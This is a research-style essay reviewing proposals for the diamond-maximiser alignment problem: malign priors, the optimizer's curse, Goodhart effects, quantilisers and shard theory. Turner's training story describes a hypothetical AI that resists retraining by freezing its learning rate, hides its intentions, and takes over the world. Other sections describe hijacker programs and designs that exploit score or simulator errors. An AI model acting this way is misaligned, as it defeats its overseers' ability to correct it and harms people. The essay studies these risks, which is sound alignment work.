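The agents also need a great deal of computing power. They live in a computable universe, so they can't run the full Solomonoff prior, but they must know roughly what it predicts to control it. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (nostalgebraist, 2024) points out that controlling the prior must therefore take much less computing power than using it. One reply is that algorithms for the same problem often differ enormously in efficiency. This makes a shortcut plausible but doesn't identify one for this problem.

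If agents in different universes want opposite things, their efforts could cancel out. Xu replies that a single universe may have most of the influence, because weight falls quickly with length. If the second-simplest universe takes 20 more bits than the simplest, it gets only about a millionth of the weight. A commenter on Wyeth's post objects that being in a simulation reveals nothing about what the simulators want. Wyeth answers that their goals may still have enough in common to push decisions in one direction.

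Experience should also count against the hostile hypothesis. Suppose it predicts a 10% chance of interference at each important moment, and 100 such moments pass without interference. Its weight relative to the honest hypothesis falls by a factor of about 38,000, or 15 bits. Wei Dai thinks the simulators could avoid this loss by stopping each run after they interfere and using the freed computing power to simulate the uninterrupted history again. Wyeth still expects the threat to fade, but slowly enough to affect decisions for many years.

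A guarantee about prediction errors gives only limited protection. If the prior limits programs' length and running time, the total error in bits can't exceed roughly the length of the best efficient predictor. If that predictor is 11,000 bits long, the bound still allows 1,100 events to which the AI had given a chance of only 1 in 1,024. Another commenter points out that a hostile predictor could save its false predictions for the few occasions that matter most.

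Penalising long running times would weaken the argument, but perhaps not by much. The "speed prior" adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. If the hostile universe has to run a million times as long as ours, this adds only about 20 bits to the difference between their penalised lengths. A program that predicted the camera's output without simulating any universe would gain more from the penalty.

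### Simulating the AI itself

Yudkowsky, in *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, describes a threat to an AI's beliefs about what causes its sensor readings. A distant superintelligence could simulate many copies of the AI, each with the same readings. If there were 999 copies and one original, an AI that couldn't tell which one it was would conclude that it was probably a copy. It would then best explain a picture of a diamond as the output of the superintelligence's computer. A goal defined as "whatever causes these pictures" would therefore refer to something the superintelligence had chosen.

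The superintelligence doesn't have to send a signal. The AI does the damage itself, by predicting that someone would run the copies and changing its beliefs to fit. Yudkowsky lists three conditions under which he would expect this to happen by default:

- The AI reasons about what causes its sensor readings.
- It expects distant superintelligences to care about our part of the universe, and to choose as if their decisions also controlled accurate predictions of those decisions.
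- Someone can redirect its goal by changing its beliefs about its surroundings.

He recommends that most AIs not think about distant superintelligences at all. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* adds that no known task requires an AI to do so unless the AI acts autonomously on the largest scale. But a diamond maximiser is meant to act on that scale and would have to consider whether aliens might compete with it for carbon, so this safeguard would be hard to use.

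Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks the simplicity prior is a distraction. He imagines an honest oracle whose users ask whether fighting an alien civilisation or giving in to it will make their president happier in ten years. Running short simulations of an oracle at a decisive moment takes little compute, so the oracle concludes that it is probably in one. It then guesses what the simulators want and predicts that they will show it a satisfied president if the users give in. The users act on this prediction in the real universe and lose their territory.

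Matolcsi finds two mistakes in this setup. First, a simulation might contain only the oracle's point of view, so the oracle and its users can reasonably disagree about whether they are in one. Second, and more serious in his view, the setup asks for a probability without considering the stakes. Suppose there are 999 simulated crises and one real one, and the real decision affects a billion times as much as each simulated one. A crisis is then 999 times as likely to be simulated as real, but the real decision matters about a million times as much as all the simulated ones combined.

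A diamond maximiser already weighs outcomes by how much diamond they contain, so simulations that take few resources to run would have little effect on its choices. Simulators could still influence it by promising huge amounts of diamond in their own universe. An AI whose prior gave that universe too much weight would give up diamond in ours to get what they promised.

### Which premises matter

In a comment on Xu's post, Kosoy says she thinks the argument needs an AI that prefers simple explanations, has hypotheses about its own inputs and actions, and can work out which simple universes produce intelligent life and what that life would want. She argues that the details of the Solomonoff prior aren't important, and she expects similar trouble from speed priors and neural networks.

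Agents inside the candidate universes could bias the result because the AI's hypotheses are about its own inputs, so the true hypothesis needs bits to specify a bridge rule from the world to those inputs. Wyeth came to accept this part of the argument. AIXI's prior gives it no reason to expect to be in a robot, so it needs an explanation for being in one. One explanation is that it is being simulated by agents who care about decision-makers. Wyeth compares this to concluding that God exists from the fact that one can think.

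The argument also assumes that the simulators care enough about other universes to spend resources on them. Wyeth suspects that caring this much may be a philosophical mistake, and he guesses that the prior probably isn't dangerous in practice. Matolcsi also doubts that any of this matters in the real world, at least in the medium term. Their doubts are reasonable for computers we could build, but the diamond-maximiser problem assumes a far larger computer.

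Most of this argument doesn't apply to the main version of the diamond search, because a simple universe run by scheming agents gains no advantage from being simple and fails the boundary conditions. The variant that searches all mathematical universes is much more vulnerable to it, because a universe would pass if agents inside it wrote out the sensor record somewhere.

### Stopping the search early

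The author tentatively suggests stopping the search before it finds a dangerous program. The physicists would stop when they found a promising world-model, and the computer would stop at the first design to reach, say, 80% of the physically attainable diamond. The author thinks almost any design that did this well would be a real diamond-maximising AI.

For the world-models, stopping early at a single promising universe conflicts with the rest of the plan, because the designers need a representative sample to average over. They would also have to decide what counts as promising, and agents could try to look promising just as they could try to look interesting.

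Before searching the designs, the computer needs to know how much diamond is attainable. The proposal is to calculate this from limits on volume, but the true maximum also depends on how much carbon an AI could reach or make. If the estimate is more than 25% too high, no design can reach the threshold, and the search runs to the end.

Even with the right threshold, a good design has to turn up before a dangerous one. If a fraction $f$ of designs pass the test and a fraction $g$ can hijack the computer, a search in random order finds a good one first with probability:

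$$\frac{f}{f+g}$$

A program that needs $\ell$ particular bits appears in about one in $2^\ell$ settings of the memory. If the shortest diamond maximiser needs 10 more bits than the shortest hijacker, hijackers are about 1,000 times as common, and the search will almost certainly find one first. A hijacker might well be shorter, since it only has to exploit one fault in the computer, whereas a diamond maximiser has to take over galaxies. If the computer has no such faults, $g$ is zero and the search doesn't need to stop early to avoid hijackers.

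Stopping the search early also doesn't avoid the agents who already live in the candidate universes, because the computer simulates them while testing the first design. It weakens the protection against impostors too. In a full search, a design that uses 5% of its resources to check whether its world is real would lose to an equally capable design that doesn't check, but it could pass if the search stops at a threshold of 80%.

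## Does picking the highest-scoring design exploit errors in the score?

The design search can go wrong even without hostile agents. Some designs score too high because of mistakes in the simulator or in its test for diamond, and choosing the highest score favours these designs. The harm depends on the worst mistakes, which can be far worse than the typical ones.

### Why the highest score is usually too high

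Suppose you have an unbiased estimate of what each of several options is worth, and you choose the option with the highest estimate. That estimate is probably high partly because the option is good and partly because of luck, so on average the option will be worth less than its estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. In the paper's simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average.

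The effect is weaker if one option is clearly the best. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, report that when the true values are 1 apart, the average overestimate is 0.54 and the chooser finds the best option 73% of the time. When they are 3 apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. (The original paper had put the 0.54 at only 0.22, because of a mistake in its own simulation.)

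More options make the overestimate larger. Let $M$ be the number of designs, and suppose their errors are independent and normal with standard deviation $s$. The chance that one error exceeds $x$ is roughly $e^{-x^2/2s^2}$, so about $M e^{-x^2/2s^2}$ designs have errors that large. The largest error is near the point where this number falls to 1:

$$M e^{-x^2/2s^2} = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = s\sqrt{2 \ln M}$$

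| Number of designs | Average largest error | $s\sqrt{2 \ln M}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 $s$ | 1.5 $s$ |
| 30 | 2.0 $s$ | 2.6 $s$ |
| 1,000 | 3.2 $s$ | 3.7 $s$ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 $s$ | 5.3 $s$ |

The formula is slightly too high for small searches, but the gap closes as $M$ grows. The largest error grows so slowly with $M$ that it isn't much of a problem in ordinary searches. But the design search is far larger. A memory of $10^{15}$ bits, or 125 terabytes, has $2^{10^{15}}$ settings, for which the formula gives a largest error of about 37 million times $s$.

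Unlike the errors assumed above, real errors have limits. If the simulator conserves matter, it can't count less than zero diamond or more than the available carbon could make, whereas a normal curve allows errors of any size. Real errors are also correlated, because every design runs on the same simulator. If it overstates every design's diamond output by 10%, the ranking doesn't change. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.99, the part of each error unique to its design has only a tenth of the full standard deviation, and the 37 million becomes 3.7 million. Many designs also differ only in bits that never affect what the machine does. If only a million bits matter, the largest error is about 1,200 times $s$.

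The example still shows that we can infer very little about the winning design's error from typical errors. If physicists could check a trillion random designs against reality, the largest error they found would be about seven times $s$, and they might reasonably conclude that the simulator was excellent. The full search would find larger errors that no such test could reveal, up to whatever limit the simulator imposes.

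A firm limit on the errors would be valuable, though. If no score is wrong by more than $B$, the highest-scoring design makes at most $2B$ less diamond than the best design. For example, suppose the best design would make 100 tonnes and no score is off by more than 10 tonnes. The best design then scores at least 90, and the highest-scoring design scores at least as much, so it makes at least 80 tonnes.

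### When an inflated score leads to a bad choice

The highest-scoring design can be a good choice even if it yields less diamond than its score predicts. Suppose the designs' true amounts of diamond also follow a normal curve, with the same standard deviation as the errors. On average, half of the winner's lead over the mean score is real and half is error, and its true amount is about 71% as far above the mean as the best design's. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) proves that for normal curves, stronger selection keeps raising the true value even if the errors are correlated with it, as long as the true values vary more than the errors do.

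The result is very different if the errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose the true values lie between 0 and 1, and a design scores 1,000. The error must be 999 if the design is worth 1, and 1,000 if it is worth 0. With normal errors of standard deviation 1, either error is extremely unlikely, but the smaller one is about $10^{434}$ times as likely as the larger, so the score is overwhelming evidence that the design is good. If the chance of an error above $x$ instead falls as $1/x^3$, the smaller error is only 0.3% more likely, so the score is almost no evidence of the design's true value.

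*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works through such a case. As selection becomes stricter, the average true value of the selected options first rises, then falls sharply, and ends up where it would have been with no selection. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a more general version of this result for errors that are independent of the true value and have sufficiently heavier tails than the true value.

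Light tails don't guarantee a good result either if some kinds of option have larger errors than others. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true values follow a normal curve with standard deviation 1. The score is exactly right for options worth less than −1 or more than 1, but has a normal error with standard deviation 2 for the mediocre options in between. A score of 10 can then come from an option worth 10 or from a mediocre option with a large positive error, and the second happens more than $10^{16}$ times as often. Selecting harder therefore pushes the average true value of the selected options back towards zero.

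This matters for reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. The two that Kwa and colleagues examined seemed to have light-tailed scores, yet earlier experiments had found that optimising too hard against such models made the real answers worse. They suspect the errors depend on the quality of the answer. The same problem could easily arise in the diamond search, because the simulator will be most accurate for designs that use well-understood machinery and least accurate for those that drive matter into states its programmers never tested.

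El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a worse case, in which the worst options have the heaviest-tailed errors. Selection then makes the true value fall without limit, even though the errors average zero and have the same variance for every option. The amount of diamond can't fall below zero, but the selected design could still make none.

One remedy is to distrust extreme scores. Smith and Winkler's Bayesian correction moves each score towards the value expected beforehand. If every score is equally unreliable, this makes the forecast more realistic but doesn't change which design wins, since scores of 80, 90 and 100 might become 40, 45 and 50. The correction changes the winner only if the designers know which scores to trust less, so that a doubtful 100 might shrink to 50 while a reliable 90 shrinks only to 81. But the alignment researchers Turner and Baker (2022), in *Don't design agents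 which exploit adversarial inputs*, point out that the designers' prior expectations and estimates of reliability can be wrong too, and a wide enough search will find the designs for which they are most wrong.

### What the definition of diamond lets in

Even with a perfect simulator, a bad test for diamond could give the highest score to something else. Yudkowsky's definition, which counts carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, accepts some atoms that aren't in diamonds. A maximiser makes whatever scores best, so this flaw matters only if another material can score at least as well as diamond for the same resources.

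| Material | Carbon atoms that count |
|---|---|
| Diamond, away from the surface | All |
| Lonsdaleite, away from the surface | All |
| Neopentane | 1 in 5 |
| Graphite | None |

Lonsdaleite, also known as hexagonal diamond, is a rare form of carbon found in some meteorites. Its atoms have the same four bonds as diamond's but stack in a different pattern. The definition gives an agent no reason to prefer one to the other, so the agent might fill galaxies with lonsdaleite if that were easier to make. Most people would probably consider this only slightly wrong. Anyone who wanted only ordinary diamond could add the stacking pattern to the definition.

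Neopentane is a gas at room temperature. Each molecule has a central carbon atom bonded to four other carbon atoms, which are bonded mostly to hydrogen. The central atom counts as diamond, which is a slight flaw in the definition, but an agent would get only one point for every five carbon atoms it used this way, compared with nearly five points in a large crystal.

No material can score higher than diamond on this measure, since no carbon atom can count more than once. The only materials that come close are those in which nearly every carbon atom has four carbon neighbours. These include some carbons used in hard coatings, which lack diamond's regular structure. If every carbon atom in such a material had four carbon neighbours, it could tie with diamond, so a designer who wants to exclude it should require a crystal.

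### Scores that don't look at atoms

The proposal's last resort, a score based on large-scale properties, is much weaker. The author admits that a rule about what process Y does to material X might produce an agent that maximises the process instead of diamond, though the two usually occur together.

Putting graphite under enormous pressure goes together with making diamond because people who do the first are usually trying to do the second. The design search just picks the design with the highest score. Suppose a design needs 10 units of energy for each tonne of graphite, but only 1 unit for each tonne of a kind of tar that passes the simulator's checks for graphite. Under pressure, the graphite becomes diamond and the tar only heats up. With 1,000 units of energy, a design that uses graphite makes 100 tonnes of diamond and scores 100, while a design that uses tar makes no diamond and scores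 1,000.

If the score counts each conversion, a design could also squeeze graphite into diamond, heat the diamond until it turns back into graphite, and repeat. Rules against tar and repeated squeezing would stop these two tricks, but the programmers have to think of every trick that scores higher than making diamond as intended. The search tries all of them, so a rule that is right in 99.9% of industrial cases could still fail completely.

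### Does a stricter score solve the problem?

The author recognises that a search this large would strongly exploit even a slight flaw in the score, but thinks the score will very probably be right. The author also thinks the designers can make the score strict enough to count only real diamond, even if it misses some.

This is convincing as a claim about definitions. The score could count only carbon atoms deep inside large crystals, with the right bond lengths and angles, that stay in place for a thousand years. Leaving out small stones and surfaces would do far less harm than accepting tar, because a maximiser could still make plenty of diamond that qualified.

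But a strict definition of diamond can only be used to check the atoms in the simulation, not whether those atoms would exist in reality. Suppose the simulator switches to its rough atomic model wherever there is a lot of carbon, and a rounding error in the switch creates one extra carbon atom for every billion already there. The error is far too small to matter in ordinary use. But a design that pushed a lump of carbon back and forth across the threshold a million times a second would double the simulated carbon in under 12 minutes and multiply it by more than $10^{37}$ in a day. The simulated result could be flawless diamond by any definition, while the real machine would only shake a lump of carbon.

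The programmers could and should catch this by checking that the total amount of matter never changes. Testing the leading designs on several independent simulators would catch other accidental mistakes, but not an error in the physics that all the simulators shared. The author's claim holds if the simulator is right about everything the winning design does, but the search is unusually good at finding designs that the simulator gets wrong.

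### Turner's objection

Turner thinks the whole approach of choosing whatever an evaluator rates highest is the problem. He and Baker describe systems with two parts, an actor that proposes plans and a grader that rates them. An actor that optimizes only for the rating will look for plans that fool the grader, and a better actor will find more of them. Searching every possible plan for the highest-rated one has the same effect, even without an actor.

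Turner and Baker illustrate this with two children. One cares about working hard and behaving well, and the other cares about what his mother would rate as working hard and behaving well. At first they act alike. Then the second child notices that his mother has a crush on his gym teacher and unknowingly gives higher ratings to plans that involve being near the teacher. As he gets cleverer, he finds bigger flaws in her judgement, until he is looking for a string of symbols that would make her give an absurdly high rating, whereas the first child has no reason to look for such flaws.

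They think a simpler goal doesn't help, because a powerful search over real-world plans would exploit a grader for petting dogs or planting flowers just as it would exploit one for human values. Their examples include a model that predicts each plan's consequences and counts the diamond crystals a century later. Its predictions may be wrong, its test for diamond may be wrong, or the highest-scoring plan may make diamonds that last only until the count. This example is very close to the diamond search, and a stricter definition of diamond fixes only the test.

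One commenter on the essay replied that planning may be too useful to give up, in which case people will have to find safe ways of searching for high-scoring plans. Turner answered that he doesn't object to planning, only to making a grader's output the goal. Another commenter argued that an AI that doesn't pick the best-rated plan would lose to an equally well-equipped AI that does. Turner thinks this is backwards, because an AI that considers every plan has to waste effort defending its own judgement against the worst of them. That is a good answer for real machines, but not for the diamond search, where computation is free. Even so, free computation doesn't make the grader more accurate.

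The same commenter questioned whether a narrower search really avoids the problem, since people consider only a few plans at a time yet still talk themselves into cults and crazy ideologies. Turner conceded that dangerous ideas may be more common than he had thought, but he still sees an important difference between an agent that sometimes stumbles on a plan that fools it and an agent that is looking for one. The discussion also covered the comparison with grant-makers, who choose among competing proposals, some of them deceptive, and cope by improving their evaluations. Turner replied that nobody designing a charity from scratch would fill it with people whose only aim was to impress the grant-makers.

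Someone else proposed replacing the maximum with a softmax, which chooses at random but strongly favours higher scores. This doesn't help if the highest false score is far above the rest. In a typical softmax, a design's weight might be $e^{\text{score}/10}$, so a design with a false score of 1,000 would have about $10^{39}$ times the weight of one with an accurate score of 100.

Turner's objection holds for the diamond search unless the score is exact or its worst error is small. In a universe of ten cells with known rules, the computer could calculate every score exactly, so picking the maximum would be safe. A real search would have only an approximate simulator. Turner's alternative is to train an agent to value diamonds directly, which avoids the search.

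### Sampling from the better designs

In 2016, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the quantiliser, which limits how much a search can exploit errors in a score. It starts with a base distribution, a way of picking designs at random without looking at their scores. It then ranks the designs by score and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$, whereas a maximiser picks the highest-scoring design.

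This comes with a guarantee. If a fraction $p$ of the designs in the base distribution are disastrous, the worst case is that all of them are in the top fraction, so the chance of picking one is at most:

$$\frac{p}{q}$$

If one design in a million is disastrous and the quantiliser picks from the top 1%, the chance of picking a disastrous design is at most 1 in 10,000. This bound holds no matter how wrong the scores are. Unlike a softmax, a quantiliser uses only the ranking, so once a design is in the top fraction, a higher score doesn't make it more likely to be picked.

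The diamond search has no good value of $q$ if the base distribution is all memory settings. Suppose the shortest diamond maximiser needs a billion particular bits, so about one design in $2^{10^9}$ is a maximiser. Almost all of the top 1% of designs would then be useless. To have a decent chance of picking a maximiser, the designers would have to set $q$ near $2^{-10^9}$, and the guarantee would then allow the risk of disaster to grow by a factor of $2^{10^9}$.

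At that setting, the result depends on which kind of high scorer is more common. If a design can exploit the simulator with only a million particular bits, such designs are $2^{999{,}000{,}000}$ times as common as maximisers, and the quantiliser will almost certainly pick one if they score equally well. The same comparison of lengths determines whether stopping the search early would work. Quantilising can even be worse than taking the highest-scoring design. If the exploits score slightly less than the best design that doesn't exploit the simulator, taking the maximum gives that design, while sampling probably gives an exploit. A quantiliser does better when false high scores are rarer than real ones. Turner and Baker similarly doubt that any top fraction of uniformly random plans would consist mostly of plans that make diamonds.

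El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb is that, when the true value is bounded and the errors have heavy tails, selecting a smaller top fraction than about $\sqrt{\rho^{-2} - 1}$ can do harm, where $\rho$ is the correlation between score and true value. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. To pick one design from $2^{10^{15}}$, the correlation would have to differ from 1 by less than one part in $2^{2 \times 10^{15}}$. The rule is too pessimistic if the true values also have heavy tails, which is plausible here because nearly all designs make nothing and a few make galaxies of diamond. In one such example in their paper, harm begins only when selection reaches about one option in four million, but the design search is vastly more selective than that.

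A better base distribution would help. The quantiliser could sample from designs that a careful team of engineers might write, which would rarely exploit a rounding error by accident. If one such design in a million made a lot of diamond and one in a trillion exploited the simulator, picking from the top millionth would keep the risk of an exploit to no more than one in a million. But the quantiliser would need a trustworthy model of the engineers, and the engineers would need some chance of writing a good design. The result would also be roughly the best of a million human attempts, which might make a great deal of diamond but probably far less than the problem requires.

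## Is a solution that needs unlimited computation of any use?

No computer could ever run the design search. A memory of 1,024 bytes has about $10^{2466}$ possible settings. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Even if computers could already test $10^{30}$ settings a year, that growth would have to continue for more than 2,400 years before they could test them all in a year. Each extra byte of memory would add about 2.4 years. The proposal can therefore be useful only for what people learn by working on it, and alignment researchers disagree about what that is.

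### Soares's case for the problem

The application problem, which Soares helped set, is to build an AI that definitely optimises for one particular simple thing. He thinks anyone who knew how to do this, even in a simplified model with impossible amounts of computation, would have learned something important about how to point an AI's thinking at targets in general. An AI that makes a little diamond doesn't meet the challenge. Neither does one that probably makes a decent amount but spends many of its resources on other things, though he counts that as more progress.

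In a later online discussion, a defender of this view added that solving the problem would show that people had become less confused about goals and optimisation, and that the aim is not to build the maximiser itself. People might then be able to build powerful systems out of parts that are easier to analyse, test and limit. An engineer had asked why developers shouldn't just give an AI small jobs, such as laying out a diamond factory or cleaning the machines, with fences and timers to limit accidents. The defender agreed that a sensible developer would work this way, using the weakest AI that could do each job, but said that other developers would eventually build stronger systems, so somebody would still have to understand how to aim them.

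A theory that assumes unlimited computation can be useful even if nobody can run the computation. Searching every line of play to the end defines perfect chess, and practical programs approximate it by looking a limited distance ahead and estimating who is winning. Genewein and colleagues similarly use universal AI as formal grounding for their study of systems between human level and the theoretical limit.

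However, even if the design search worked, it would provide little of what Soares wants. By design, it ignores how an AI works inside and searches directly over consequences. It would produce a string of bits that makes diamond, but nobody would know how the string represents diamond. To get a string for a different goal, the designers would have to run the whole search again with a new score. Hibbard's agent and infra-Bayesian physicalism are more promising in this respect because they are attempts to explain how a goal can refer to something in a world-model. Part of that explanation might still hold on a real computer.

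### What the author of the search concluded

The author concedes that the approach cannot be used at all without an impossible computer, but thinks it shows where the difficulty lies. When every limit on the search is removed, the size of the search space becomes the problem.

The argument starts from the claim that building a powerful AI is chaotic, because small changes to the design lead to very different futures. Ideally, people would check those futures before choosing a design. But they can't check them all, and they have no method for picking out the important ones, because "important" only means important to humans. If they build something to search for them, it will be much better at searching than they are, so it will exploit any mistake in their description of what to look for. They would need similar searching power to find those mistakes first.

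The search system must therefore be powerful enough to search the possible futures, yet simple enough for people to specify its objective correctly. Power usually brings complexity, but the two aren't the same, so the author expects some clever compromises to exist. It's unclear whether any of them meets both requirements, or whether people could find one that does.

A large search does no harm if every score is exact, but it makes any faults in the score or the hardware worse. This also applies to ordinary computers, whenever a system tries far more options than its designers can check.

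The author also found that the problem leaves several questions open, and that the answers decide whether some approaches can work at all:

| Open question | Why it matters for the design search |
|---|---|
| May the designers use the computer more than once? | The physicists rerun the filter each time they revise the laws. |
| Does time matter? | Getting the laws right could take decades. |
| Is the computer a physical object? | If so, the simulation has to leave it out, and hostile programs can exploit its faults. |
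| Must the AI be able to revise its physics? | The search chooses a design for one fixed set of laws. |

Yudkowsky's original statement of the problem leaves fewer of these questions open than the list suggests. The computer is physical except in the unreflective version, and asking for a program seems to rule out decades of revision by physicists. The amount of diamond required also counts against a design that can't learn new physics. The design search needs the easier answer to every question, and the author accepts that it might fail even then.

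The idealisations may also distort people's intuitions. They place the computer outside physics while keeping the messiness of the rest of the physical world. But alignment is about what happens when a physical machine runs a certain computation, and someone who works on the idealised version for long enough may lose sight of this. For example, the hostile agents in the design search seem manageable when the computer is idealised, but not when it is a real machine.

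The author has no strong argument that the problem omits anything fundamental, and suspects that the worry comes partly from choosing a method that has more trouble than most when the computer is part of the physical world. Specifying that the unlimited computer is physical might not help, since such a machine may make as little sense as one outside physics.

### Turner's alternative

Turner thinks Soares and his colleagues chose the wrong problem. He considers it extremely hard and unnatural to make an AI that reflects on its own motives and ends up caring about a single quantity such as diamond. The equivalent for human values would be an AI that perfectly maximises them, but he would aim for one that helps people and has other goals too. He also thinks that assuming unlimited computation leads people towards designs that consider every option and take the best, as the design search does,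 which he regards as basically impossible to align. But the assumption doesn't force anyone to take the maximum, since a quantiliser can use just as much computation.

Turner (2022), in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, describes how ordinary training might produce an AI that makes a huge amount of diamond without maximising it. He presents it as a plausible story with invented details. It uses shard theory, which holds that training gives an agent many separate motives, called shards, and that each one influences its decisions in certain situations. The story goes as follows:

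1. A large network learns to predict data that contain more diamonds than usual, and forms a concept of diamond. It then learns to control a robot by imitating people, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them.
2. The designers reward the robot for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching other things, such as sapphires, chairs and shiny white objects.
3. The tasks become harder, progressing to chess games and difficult mazes, but there is always a diamond at the end. The motive to get diamonds therefore grows more than the motive to win games or solve mazes.
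4. The designers offer gambles. They penalise the agent for taking two certain diamonds and reward it for taking a 50% chance of five, which is worth 2.5 on average.
5. The AI comes to understand its own training. It realises that further training could weaken its interest in diamonds and so lead to fewer of them. It prevents this by testing changes on a copy of itself, restoring earlier versions or setting its learning rate to zero.
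6. The AI takes over the world, and its motives settle into one stable goal in which diamonds dominate.

Turner's test is only whether the AI in this story makes diamonds rather than pursuing something that correlated with them in training, so the AI can pass even if it kills everyone.

The second step comes early, before the agent knows it is in training, so it can't fake an interest in diamonds. The penalties rule out some mistaken motives, because an agent that wants any gem will approach the sapphires and one that wants anything shiny will approach the white objects. An agent that wants whatever looks like a diamond to the robot's camera could still avoid the penalties. Turner expects the motive to form around the real diamond concept instead, because the network already uses that concept to represent what is nearby. Researchers could also look inside the network and choose objects that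 can be told apart only by using the diamond concept.

If this works, nobody has to define diamond. The agent seeks typical diamonds, much as a person can want one without deciding how pure it must be. But Turner lists several open questions, including one about ontology. If the AI at first thinks it is a robot and later discovers that it runs on many servers, it's unclear what its desire to be near diamonds would refer to. Training therefore doesn't remove the problem of ontology identification, although it may make ordinary cases easier.

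The plan also relies on early training having a lasting influence, which one commenter doubted. Each update changes a very large network only slightly, so the order of training may matter less as networks grow. An update may also strengthen every motive that fits the reward, instead of mainly the one that formed first. The commenter conceded that more data or larger updates might restore the effect.

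### Soares's objections and Turner's answers

Soares replied in October 2022 that the plan wouldn't produce a highly intelligent AI. He argued that training focused only on diamonds produces an unintelligent robot that steers towards them. If the designers add tasks that require thought, they also reward other goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Turner answered that his chess games and mazes do require thought, and agreed that the AI would develop other motives. He also suggested that the network could surpass the people it imitates by recombining skills it learned from them. Similarly, simple statistical rules often beat human experts, since experts tend to know which facts matter but weigh them badly.

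Soares's next objection was that the AI might learn to want the wrong things: glittering objects, stones cut in a certain style, or being near diamonds rather than having diamonds exist. Turner agreed that the right motive might not form properly, and called this one of the main ways the plan could fail. But he expected fairly simple changes to training to fix it, and asked why the AI wouldn't want diamonds as well as these other things.

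Soares and Turner disagree most about what happens when the AI reflects on its conflicting motives. Soares pointed out that a person who couldn't kill a hundred thousand people one at a time might still drop a nuclear bomb. On reflection, that person could decide to care more about distant victims or less about nearby ones. The stronger motive doesn't necessarily prevail, because someone who loudly enjoys mocking a rival group may later decide that their faint unease about it was right. Soares saw no argument in the plan that an AI with many motives would settle on diamonds. Turner replied that he had given one. He argued that an AI that decides mainly by the number of diamonds will reject any new goal that leads to fewer of them.

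Soares also thinks that whatever best satisfies such a mixture of motives probably won't contain diamond, even if the mixture includes wanting diamond. Suppose the AI gives diamonds a weight of 0.7 and winning games a weight of 0.3. A tonne of matter can provide one unit of diamond, or three units of game-winning if the AI makes it into computers. If the AI adds up the weighted values, diamond scores 0.7 per tonne and games score 0.9, so it makes no diamond. If the AI instead divides the matter between the two motives in proportion to their weights, 70% of it becomes diamond.

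Turner expects something closer to the second outcome. He thinks a strong diamond motive would stop the agent from adopting a goal that did nothing to satisfy it, and that the agent could compromise between motives, for instance by using one kind of comet for diamonds and another for something else. This is reasonable if the diamond motive is strong and influences the decision, and if the agent foresees the consequences. But another commenter suspected that the motives most closely tied to planning and reflection, such as doing science or seeking power, would have the most influence. The training plan doesn't guarantee that wanting diamonds would be one of them.

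Other commenters drew on evolution. One argued that people haven't stopped having children as they became smarter and more powerful, even though evolution gave them many separate drives instead of a single desire to spread their genes. Another replied that birth rates fall as education and income rise. If women had 1.5 children each on average, each generation would be about 71% as large as the last, and after ten generations about 3% of the population would remain. The first commenter answered that this was still far from total indifference to children. The comparison suggests that a trained goal could partly survive an increase in intelligence, but it is weak evidence about an AI that can rewrite itself.

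Finally, Soares said that even if the plan worked a little, it wouldn't teach anyone how to aim an idealised system reliably. Turner compared the plan to the advice to use deep learning for computer vision, which is good advice even though it doesn't explain how the resulting network recognises anything. The comparison is weaker than it looks. Engineers can test a vision network on new pictures, but the AI in Turner's story hides its intentions until it can take over, so its good behaviour wouldn't show that training had worked. A supporter of repeated experiments also noted that after a million training runs, the agents that seemed to care most about diamonds might just be the best liars. Turner's plan therefore depends on examining the network before the AI can deceive anyone.

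### Is defining diamond the easy part?

In an online discussion about aiming AI at goals, Roger Dearnaley argues that defining diamond isn't hard for an AI that contains a language model. The language model already encodes diamond's crystal structure and optical properties, the half-life of carbon-14 and a vast number of related facts. Even if the AI's world-model has a different ontology, he thinks only one translation will fit this network of facts best. Similarly, physicists can find Newton's laws inside relativistic quantum field theory, because those laws describe how large, slow objects behave.

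He also drafts a specification for training. It counts moles of diamond, limits the share of carbon-14 and excludes atoms too close to a surface or a crystal defect. It subtracts the diamond that would have existed if the AI had shut down permanently as soon as it was created. This amount is the same whatever the AI does, so subtracting it doesn't change which plan is best. The draft may contain mistakes, but he thinks a crystallographer, a geologist and a jeweller could find them, perhaps with an AI asking them questions. People already write specifications like this in situations where others try to get round them.

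Dearnaley thinks the hard part is inner alignment, which means getting a trained system to pursue the goal its designers specified. Training with his specification might produce an AI that wants diamond, or one that wants to fool the estimator of how much diamond there is. He tentatively suggests training the estimator separately, but doesn't claim this solves the problem. He says an agent like AIXI would avoid the inner alignment problem because its designers could insert a goal directly.

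Another commenter replied that this would be enough for an AI that makes more diamond in familiar circumstances. Maximising diamond in unfamiliar circumstances too is harder, and Soares's colleagues consider that the important problem. Dearnaley asked which part of his specification would fail there, since it consists mostly of crystallography and isotope ratios.

A strict enough definition of diamond can exclude doubtful materials. The weaker point is translating that definition into the AI's world-model. In de Blanc's method, two opposite translations of a hidden switch fit equally well. A large network of facts about diamond makes such ties unlikely, but those facts come from circumstances people have already seen. A translation could fit all of them and still go wrong in some extreme state of matter, and a powerful maximiser would have a reason to create that state if the translation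 scored it highly. Plugging the goal into AIXI would therefore still require a reliable way to measure diamond in each of its hypotheses.

### When should a goal stop changing?

Turner later wrote that he had burned out before getting past the basics of shard theory and had turned to experiments instead. He reports that a maze-solving network showed several motives that depended on the situation. One critic later accepted that the theory describes current language models fairly well, but expects smarter systems to become more coherent, and possibly to maximise some goal or start pursuing reward itself.

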